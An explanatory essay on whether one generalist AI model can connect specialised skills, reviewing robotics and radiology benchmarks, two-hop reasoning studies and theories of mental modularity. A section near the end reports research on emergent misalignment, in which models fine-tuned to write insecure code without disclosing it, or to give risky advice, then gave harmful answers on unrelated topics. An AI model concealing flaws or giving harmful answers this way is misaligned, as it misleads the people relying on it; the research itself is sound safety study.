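*L* = −Σ *m*ᵢ log *p*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁),

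where *s*ᵢ is the *i*th item in the sequence and *p* is the probability the network gave it, based on everything before it. The number *m*ᵢ is 1 for items the model has to produce, such as words and movements, and 0 for items it only receives, such as camera images. *L* is small when the network gives a high probability to the word a person wrote or the movement a human demonstrator made.

Every example adjusts the same parameters, so training on captions about cups could improve the way a robot reaches for one. But a large network might learn its tasks almost independently, so researchers have to measure how much training on one task helps with another.

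### Gato and RoboCat

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single model that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks. With one set of parameters, Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It used the preceding context to determine whether to produce a word, a button press or a joint movement, so nobody had to switch it between tasks, as they would with a set of specialist models.

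One DeepMind executive announced that "the game is over" in the quest for AGI. Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* replied that DeepMind's Gato model could do all the tasks the company reported, but rarely as well as other systems of the time. Training on one kind of task brought only limited benefits for others. Gato showed that one network could learn hundreds of skills, which is a weaker result than showing that the skills help each other.

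DeepMind's next model of this kind, RoboCat, controlled several types of robot arm. It learned 250 tasks and outperformed networks trained on single tasks, although it was only three to six times their size, according to *RoboCat* (2023). Separate networks for all 250 tasks would have needed roughly 40 to 80 times as many parameters in total as RoboCat. But RoboCat did need a large enough network to do well on the harder simulated tasks.

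### Gains from mixed training

Google's PaLM-E provided clearer evidence of transfer. Its developers joined an already trained language model, PaLM, to an already trained image network, then trained the two together on robot data as well as ordinary text and images. The largest version had 562 billion parameters. A request could mix words with images, measurements of a robot's state and representations of a 3D scene. The model responded in text, such as a list of steps for other software to carry out.

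*PaLM-E* (2023) reports that in three robot domains, a model trained on the full mixture of data did significantly better than one trained only on data from that domain. The survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) cites this as positive transfer. However, the better model also started from pretrained networks, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of mixing the data from the benefit of pretraining. PaLM-E is also not a clean example of training one model as opposed to joining several, because its developers did both.

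Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 paper from 21 institutions, tested whether training on data from other robots could improve a robot's performance. It pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. On robots with little data of their own, RT-1-X, a fairly small model trained on part of this pool, succeeded about 50 per cent more often on average than the methods individual laboratories had developed for them. On robots with plenty of data, it did no better than models trained on each robot's data alone, apparently because it was too small to learn from such varied data.

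A much larger model, RT-2-X, did benefit. The researchers tested it on skills that appeared in another robot's recordings but not in those of the robot it was controlling. It succeeded about three times as often as its predecessor, and much of the gain disappeared when they left the other robot's recordings out of training. This is unusually direct evidence that the model used what it had learned from one robot to control another.

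Google DeepMind has since extended this to robots with very different bodies. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that controls a pair of table-mounted arms, another two-armed robot and a humanoid without separate training for each. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the robots could also perform tasks that only one of the others had encountered in training.

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) mixed domains that are further apart, training one model to handle objects, navigate, play video games and operate software on a screen. In simulated rooms it had not seen before, the model picked up the right object 83 per cent of the time and beat a policy that received the simulator's exact data about the scene.

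These results support the reply to Simon and Voss, but the domains have a lot in common. A kitchen, a warehouse and many video games all contain objects that a player or robot can approach and move. None of these projects tested whether learning to move a robot arm helps a model find a tumour.

### A robot on the production line

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a pilot at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, the Apollo 2 humanoid robot used the model to take loose metal brackets out of crates and arrange them on trays in the order each car required. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time on working production lines, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

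A 4 per cent failure rate is high for a factory. If it applies to each part and the errors are independent, the robot would fill a tray of ten parts correctly only about 66 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁰), unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes, as it sometimes did. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4 per cent to be difficult. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks.

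DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, from tying a bow to moving liquid with a pipette. But engineers gave it several weeks of further training for the factory, so the 96 per cent figure is for a broad model prepared for one job.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes two models, each with "a specialist role". A reasoning model makes plans, and a vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into movements. At Mercedes-Benz, the reasoning model kept track of the work while the other controlled the arms and hands, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Even a leading product of broad training therefore passes results between two systems, although the two have far more knowledge in common than a tumour detector and a driving system do.

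### Language models in control of a humanoid

General language models, sold mainly for conversation, programming and office work, can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, had nine of them control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on that task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

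Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that the best of nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. All nine could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, and Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. But no model put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher the models placed only five dishes in the rack. Every model that got a box onto a shelf squeezed it between the robot's palms instead of gripping it.

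The models moved the robot by writing code, and a separate controller kept it from falling over. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves, and never got the same humanoid to stand up from the floor. They did much better when they instructed a controller that was already able to make a robot walk or grasp.

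Direct control has improved quickly since then. In Anthropic's tests of a robot arm on kitchen tasks, the best general model succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time, while MolmoAct, a specialised VLA, had scored 86 per cent. About two months later, OpenAI released the first version of Astra. When the testing group Robocurve had Astra place a block in a bowl, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Claude Fable 5, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

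Longer jobs remain very difficult. Robots' Last Exam, a set of simulated tests published in November 2026, includes 16 complete workflows in places such as cafés, shops and laboratories. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of them with free-floating grippers and a movable camera, and Astra completed one. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that all nine models failed every workflow when they used a realistic robot body. Fable 5.2 had completed 46 of 80 shorter tasks, but in a whole workflow an early mistake can make every later step impossible.

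### Specialised robot models

RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, compares general models with specialised ones more directly. Astra briefly had the highest average. It did very well on tasks that required some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but poorly on ones that required precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite pattern. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that a few more precision tasks could have put another model first.

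An average over such different tasks is a poor way to choose a model. A laboratory that needs a robot to load tubes all day would do better with the specialised model, whatever its rank on the leaderboard. The split in results fits how developers trained the two kinds of model, since text contains plenty of arithmetic but very little about how hard to press on a tube.

Specialised models are also much faster. Physical Intelligence's π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, takes 73 milliseconds to compute one second of movement. Astra probably has trillions of parameters and has to pause for seconds at a time. Robocurve tested Claude Opus 5 on putting a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper. It succeeded, but took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

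### Generalist models as radiologists

Scan reading is a harder test for generalist models, because human experts and specialist systems are both very good at it. The first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), developed by a laboratory at Ashoka University in India, had 50 difficult cases. In September 2025, qualified radiologists got 83 per cent right, trainees 45 per cent and the best AI model 30 per cent. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51 per cent by November.

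RadLE 2.0, from July 2026, has 200 cases and also measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. A high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong. The model can also answer "I don't know", which scores zero.

The maximum score is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. Suppose two readers can each diagnose 90 of the 200 cases. One answers every case with full confidence and scores 90 × 10 − 110 × 10 = −200. The other answers only those 90 and scores 900. Their accuracy across all 200 cases is the same, but a hospital could rely on the second reader's answers and send the remaining cases to someone else.

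Radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap in raw accuracy was much smaller, and Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The models' main weakness was therefore guessing too often. Quattrociocchi and colleagues described the same fault in how language models judged news sources.

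This may be easier to fix than a lack of medical knowledge. On a test of general knowledge, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra's rate of invented answers was 51 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for its predecessor. Astra also got slightly more questions right. Both rates are high, though, and better judgement about general facts may not carry over to X-rays.

RadLE 2.0 compared generalist models with people and did not include a specialist system like RADAR. Most specialist systems could not attempt it, since a system built to read mammograms cannot read a brain scan. Some models with extra medical training did take part, but they did worse than the leading general models, so medical training alone evidently does not make up for a weaker model. The medically trained models tried to answer almost every case and were often wrong.

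A second benchmark points to a more basic limitation. Wu, Wu and colleagues, in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave ten models 720 cases from nine branches of radiology. Half were English teaching cases and half were routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Each model listed five possible diagnoses in order, and its score for the case was

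*S* = max(*w*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the quality of the *i*th diagnosis, from 0 for a wrong answer to 3 for a complete one, and the weight *w*ᵢ falls from 1 for the first to 0.2 for the fifth. A complete diagnosis in third place therefore scores 1.8.

All ten models averaged less than 1.5. Every model did better with images than with the patient's history alone, provided a radiologist had picked out the important ones, which is itself part of the diagnosis. When Wu and colleagues supplied whole CT and MRI scans at the full frame rate, all eight models that could process them scored between 5 and 31 per cent lower than with the selected images.

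The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would very probably do better. Even so, the result shows what a specialist system can gain from its design. RADAR processes the whole abdominal scan, organ by organ, and outperformed most of the radiologists who read the same scans. This makes it likely that RADAR would beat a current generalist model on abdominal CT scans, but doesn't prove it, because the patients and scoring differed. RADAR would be useless for most of the other cases in these benchmarks.

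### From generalist to specialist

Simon and Voss discussed a path from narrow systems to a general one. Engineers now often do the reverse, fine-tuning a broad model for one job. Waymo, for example, built EMMA by fine-tuning Gemini for driving.

Fine-tuning a broad model can take little data. In 2025 Google DeepMind adapted a robot model to new tasks with fewer than 100 examples of each. It then adapted the same model, which it had trained for only one kind of robot, to two other kinds, including a humanoid. The broad model already represents objects, instructions and movements, so it mainly has to learn how these relate in a particular job.

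Results from the Chinese company X Square Robot show why customers want a model fine-tuned for their work. Its WALL-OSS-1.0 model completed 55.1 per cent of 312 tasks on real robots with no demonstrations or adjustments for any of them. That is an impressive range, but no warehouse could use a machine that fails almost half the time. For a customer that sorts parcels, the company fine-tuned the model to turn packages over and line up their barcodes, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026).

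A parcel sorter that can do only one job may have been adapted from a model that could attempt hundreds, so its narrowness does not show that its makers lacked a general method. They may have given up breadth for reliability or speed. Specializing can also make a model less general, as when further training on mammograms made DINOv3 worse at reading mammograms from elsewhere.

### When to use which

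For a job that a company can describe in advance, a specialist system is usually faster and costs less to run. In one Robocurve experiment, Astra's attempts to stand three bottles upright with robot arms cost $164 each in AI processing. Better control software cut this to about $13, which is still far too much for a task that a person can do in seconds.

Specialist systems are also easier to test. Suppose a buyer wants 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests in a row, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3,000. So about 3,000 tests without a failure are enough for one job. A generalist model with 1,000 jobs would need about three million tests if its results on one job didn't help predict its results on the others, and the developer might replace the model before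 the testing was finished. A regulator asked to certify a system for every possible use faces much the same problem.

In The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, John Black of Brain Corp, whose robots clean floors and check shop shelves, calls the broad models behind the newest robots a black box that is "nowhere close to reaching the safety levels required". Black has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells an alternative, but Waymo gave a similar reason for not using a purely end-to-end driving system.

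Generalist models are better when nobody can list the jobs in advance. A specialist system normally scores zero on a task outside its domain, so a generalist's 55 per cent is a large improvement. A generalist model can also be extended to new machines with little engineering. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that any robot with an internet connection could become a tool for such a model, and that the model might control a car as easily as a factory arm. He accepts that language models still control robots far less well than dedicated systems, and that delays and unreliability are serious problems where safety is at stake.

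For now, combining a generalist model with a specialist one often works better than using the generalist alone. When Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a specialised vision-language-action (VLA) model, the pair did far better than the language models alone but worse than the VLA alone. The best language models tested kept most of the VLA's benefit, while older ones lost most of it. But on tasks the VLA could not do alone, the strongest supervisors improved the results. This suggests that a generalist model is most valuable as a controller when the specialist is given a task it was not built for.

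### One model for all three applications

No published study appears to have tested one model on cancer scans, driving and target identification. The Gemini family has come closest to covering the first two. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy in RadLE 2.0, and the driving model EMMA was built on a small version of Gemini, but they are separate models with different training. Versions of Claude have diagnosed scans in RadLE and ranked targets in Maven, though ranking targets from a database is a different task from recognising them in an image. Astra has driven a car in a demonstration, but only around a parking lot.

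Dalili and Mahdavi's merged network comes closest to a joint test, but it classifies small images of tissue, road signs and land, which falls far short of screening patients or driving.

This is partly because few customers would want such a test. Hospitals do not buy driving software, and armed forces keep most of their results on target recognition secret. Researchers could still use public material to test a single generalist model, with no fine-tuning between tests, on mammograms with known outcomes, a driving simulator in which other cars react, and labelled drone images.

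Current models would probably do best on the images and worst on the driving, because they respond slowly. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour would move 132 feet if the model paused for three seconds between decisions. A faster model might pass all three tests, which would make premise 1 false for the skills that the original argument treats as separate. But it could pass without using any medical knowledge to drive, since none of the tests would require that.

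## Whether one model's knowledge is connected inside it

A network that learned medicine, driving and law from the same text could still store them separately. Some of its parameters might be used only for medical questions and others only for questions about traffic. Such a model would be no better at problems that cross domains than a collection of separate specialist systems.

Researchers can test whether a model's knowledge is connected by checking if it can combine two pieces of knowledge, A and B, to reach a conclusion that nobody taught it. The model must first know A and B, in the limited sense that it correctly answers questions about each, however they are worded.

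It is hard to be sure that a model has connected two facts itself, because its training text may already link them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might work out the year and then the host, or it might answer "the United States" because its training text often mentions Johansson and that country together. They therefore leave out questions whose first and last terms may have appeared together in training. A question about a driver having a seizure has the same problem, since plenty of text discusses epilepsy and driving.

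### Two facts and one conclusion

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, avoided the problem by fine-tuning models on facts about fictional people. For example, they might train a model on the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then ask it where Russ's spouse was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing.

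For 450 of these 693 chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the researchers saved the two-hop questions for the test. They also worded each question in 30 ways so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences.

All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) answered the single-fact questions almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on the two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general ability to reason in several steps without writing them out.

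They later revised the paper, renamed it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* and withdrew that conclusion. In a new experiment, they taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that it could combine with real ones it already knew from its original training. For example, the model learned a fictional person's favourite programming language and was then asked who created that person's favourite language. This time it answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly without writing anything first.

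| Where the two facts came from | Models | Two-hop answers without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | All four | No better than chance |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Llama 3 8B | Some correct |
| The prompt | Llama 3 8B | Some correct |
| One from original training, one from fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | About 20% correct |

Twenty per cent is enough to show that the model can combine facts internally, but it is low. Llama correctly answered more than 99 per cent of questions about the invented facts and roughly 65 per cent of questions about the real ones. If knowing one fact was independent of knowing the other, Llama knew both for about 64 per cent of the questions (0.99 × 0.65) and combined them in roughly a third of those cases. Balesni and colleagues cannot explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

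Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model's ability to combine facts depends heavily on its training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97 per cent of questions about single facts, but almost none that combined two, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. Adding training text that combined facts about some of these people raised accuracy on two-fact questions to as much as 76 per cent for those people, but left it at 1 or 2 per cent for everyone else. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models had learned associations about particular individuals, not a general way of combining facts. Their largest model had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

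*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with up to 8 billion parameters in which the prompt contained all the necessary facts. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated which of three other people was born in the same year as each of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about 50 per cent of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained a few hundred words of background text.

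Neither study is strong evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are far larger and have had much more training. Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between answers with and without written steps narrows as models grow.

### Why writing down the middle step helps

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, from bottom to top, before it produces each token. To answer the question about Russ's spouse without writing out the intermediate step, the model has to identify Hay in its lower layers and then find Hay's birthplace in the layers above. If the model stores the birthplace only in its lower layers, it identifies Hay too late to retrieve the birthplace.

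The order of storage cannot be the whole explanation. If a model stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and it should get about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama's lower layers on the first fact in each pair and its higher layers on the second, and it still failed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a further cause in a small eight-layer model they trained on chains of symbols. The model had correctly identified the middle item by the fifth layer, but the upper layers could use it to find the final answer only if training had already included the second fact as the second step of some other chain. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into output, so training on single facts does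 not teach the upper layers to look up anything about an item they receive. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that the results went through the same layers a second time, the model could combine facts it had previously failed to combine.

Writing has much the same effect. Once a model has written "Hay", the name enters at the bottom layer like any other word, and the model can look up the birthplace as a single fact.

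Unlike the army truck's systems, a language model that writes a middle step has everything it has learned available at the next one. The original question is also still in its input, so a vague or incomplete step does not destroy information. These differences count against the objection that the model has only put the two facts next to each other, much as the truck's controller collects labels. Integration also does not require making a judgement in a single pass, any more than knowing how to divide requires doing long division in one's head.

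Written reasoning takes time, which matters in a moving car. A bigger problem is that a two-hop question specifies which facts to combine. The question about Russ mentions both a spouse and a birthplace, but nobody asks the doctor about seizures on the way home. Writing helps a model combine two facts once it has retrieved the first, but it does not guarantee that the model will retrieve a relevant fact that the question never mentions.

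### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Knowledge can also be disconnected in the sense that it supports one task and not a closely related one. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity accounts for the ellipses and also gives the force on the planet at every point:

*F* = *G* × *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

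where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained the same kind of network as a language model, with 109 million parameters, to predict orbits in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law, it should have needed few examples to do this.

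The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the predicted forces, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force would not depend on a planet's distance from its sun. When they instead gave the true masses and positions to a very simple model, the program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time.

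*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and given each step its own token. The tokens for neighbouring positions therefore began training with no relation to each other, and the network never learned an accurate map of space. Without that map, it could not reliably calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

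When Liu and colleagues gave their network positions as ordinary numbers, with some random noise added in training, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. It represented forces accurately only when they also restricted it to the two most recent positions. The physics helps explain this. Over a short time Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

*x*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(*x*ₜ)(Δ*t*)²,

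where the first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line and *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. With only two positions to work from, the network has to compute something like *a*. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse, and that gave more accurate predictions.

The original failure is therefore not a fixed limit of this kind of network. However, Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem in which every sun exerted the same pull. They also looked for forces in the network's representations instead of repeating the fine-tuning test, so we do not know whether the network would have used those representations on a new task. Both studies show that a network can become very good at one task without the knowledge that would make it good at the next.

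Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Only the distance changes along an orbit, so anyone who recognised the numbers as forces could have calculated the rest from one value. The models had surely encountered Newton's law many times in training and could reason in writing at any length, yet most of their answers were poor. The number of calculations may have been part of the difficulty, and newer models may well do better. But the result fits the suspicion that models can have a relevant fact and fail to retrieve it.

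The same paper contains some evidence of connection in networks trained on the board game Othello. After learning to predict legal moves, a network was tested on a task it had not trained on, judging which colour had more pieces. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for an identical network without the earlier training, so what it learned about moves evidently carried over. But when Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the whole board, the networks often got just enough of it right to determine the legal moves.

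### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models can apply concepts they define correctly. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not fit the scheme. When asked whether its word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

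The study covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the time to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40 per cent of the time to edit an example correctly. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 27.5 per cent of the time. (The published figure is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed least often at producing examples, at 23 per cent, and Qwen2-VL failed most often, at 62 per cent.

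In another test, models produced an example of a concept and later judged, in a separate conversation, whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. Written reasoning may have helped with consistency, but DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering, still misapplied concepts. It failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, tied for the worst result.

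Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The name may sometimes be unfair, because using a concept can take knowledge that its definition does not supply. Writing in a rhyme scheme, for example, takes knowledge of how words sound as well as what the scheme is, and models that learn from text get that knowledge of sound only indirectly. Some of the failures could therefore come from a missing skill rather than a broken link between two skills the model has. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are not a guide to current models.

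### Fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, which would explain both the misapplied concepts and the nonsensical forces. A fractured representation stores what should be one piece of knowledge as several disconnected pieces. For example, a model might use one piece of knowledge about why drivers stop for school buses to answer written questions and a separate piece to control a car. In an entangled representation, behaviours that should be independent affect each other in arbitrary ways.

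Kumar and colleagues draw their evidence from very small networks that each generate a single picture. Some emerged from a long process in which people chose the pictures they found interesting, and others from ordinary training to reproduce the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the first kind had far more orderly representations. Extending this finding to language models is a big step. They also challenge the assumption that representations improve as networks grow, and cite Huh and colleagues' platonic hypothesis as an example of that assumption.

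Ordinary tests could easily miss a fractured representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two networks can give the same answers on familiar data but disagree when somebody changes one underlying cause.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with chains of symbols gives some reason to think that more training can repair fractures. They took the model's representation of an item in one context and inserted it where the same item appeared in another. Early in training, this usually led to a wrong answer because the model represented the item differently in each context. Later, the model usually answered correctly after the swap, and at about the same time it became able to answer new two-hop questions. This was also a small network, but ordinary training was enough to turn its separate representations of an item into a shared one.

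### Clues scattered across training

Other experiments show models connecting more than the two-hop results suggest. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4 on examples that each contained only a small clue. In one experiment, the examples gave distances between known cities and an unnamed city labelled with a number. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning and with none of the examples in the prompt.

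No single example contained the answer. One distance narrows a city's location to a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third usually identifies which point is correct. The model therefore had to combine evidence from separate documents, which the models in the first two-hop experiment failed to do.

One likely reason for the difference is that every clue concerned the same label. Each example adjusted the model's representation of that label, and the easiest way to fit them all may have been to treat it as another name for a city the model had already learned about. The two-hop training data did not reward connecting Russ and Showing. If this is right, training connects facts when that helps predict the training text, but may not otherwise. Even with scattered clues, the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

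### One narrow lesson and many changes

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It did so in 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent to 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

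Other researchers have since produced the effect in different models and with different training data, including bad medical advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. If a model's skills were completely separate, training it on financial advice would not change its answers to unrelated questions.

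Under Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis, the effect could also be entanglement, in which one behaviour disturbs others for no good reason. But Betley and colleagues ran a control that makes this less likely. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so it apparently came from the code's purpose rather than the code itself.

Work on Qwen2.5-14B supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a small part of the model's representations that existed before fine-tuning and influences the character its answers display. Blocking that part during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and strengthening it in the original model produced such answers without fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites related findings that different kinds of narrow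 training cause nearly the same internal change, possibly because it is easier for a model to learn to be harmful in general than on only one subject.

A shared character connects domains, but it is different from shared knowledge. A model that becomes reckless about both money and medicine has not used a fact about one to reach a conclusion about the other. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that such changes in character also spread unevenly, affecting some questions much more than others.

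### People miss connections too

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept correctly can also use it, but they did not test people. They concede that a student may be able to state the quadratic formula without understanding it, and that we need to see the student apply it to find out. Models' later answers were only modestly more reliable when the models first had to answer several practical questions correctly as well as define the concept.

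A 1980 experiment suggests that people often fail to use what they know. The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a beam strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. Some of the students had just read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. Most of these students did not use the story until the researchers hinted that it might help, and then most solved the problem.

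The students had both pieces of knowledge in one brain, had met one of them only minutes earlier, and had time to think. A model's failure to connect two facts is therefore weak evidence that it stores them in separate compartments. People would not have general cognition either if it required making every connection their knowledge allows. These studies cannot show whether models miss more connections than people do, because none of them gave people and models the same problems.

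## How minds join specialised abilities, and what machines would need

People miss many connections, but they also make some that nobody prepared them for, as the doctor does on the drive home. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about how a mind with specialised parts makes such connections. Their theories are about people, but each suggests something that a machine made of specialist systems would need.

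### Fodor's central system

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules, which are fast, automatic systems that work largely in isolation. A module can use only its current input and its own stored information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, and it still looks longer after you have measured both, because what you learned by measuring does not reach the visual module. A mammography system fits this description well, since it uses only an image and its own parameters.

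Fodor thought that the modules feed a central system, which forms beliefs and makes plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains why he denied that this system could also be made of modules. Any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other, a property he called isotropy. How well the evidence supports a belief also depends on the person's beliefs as a whole, for example on which explanation makes the whole set simplest. A module is cut off from most of what the person knows, so it could not form beliefs in this way.

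Fodor was pessimistic about explaining the central system. Scientists usually explain something complicated by isolating parts that behave much the same on their own as they do within the whole. That works for modules, but not for a process that may draw on everything in the mind at once. Fodor summed this up in a mock law that the more global a mental process is, "the less anybody understands it".

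Finding relevant knowledge quickly is also difficult. A driver with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs of them, too many to check for relevance before braking. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concluded that the whole mind must consist of modules, each with access to only part of what the person knows. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a system can have access to a whole database without reading all of it. A library catalogue, for example, lets a reader find one book among millions. A machine with general cognition would likewise have to find the relevant part of its knowledge, wherever that was, without searching the rest.

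Large language models already do some of this. One answer can draw on medicine, law and traffic, so Fodor was probably too pessimistic about whether a computer could do it. His law has held up better as a claim about what we can explain, because engineers trained these models without knowing how they would work inside and are still finding out.

Human modules also seem less isolated than Fodor supposed. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, so sound can change what they see. A brain area once thought to respond only to faces also responds to cars and birds. The brain's specialised parts develop together in one body, an advantage that a tumour detector and a driving system do not have.

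### Minsky's society of agents

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that a mind needs no central system. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large number of simple agents, none of them intelligent. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, say this view goes a step further than Fodor's because it applies to everything the brain does.

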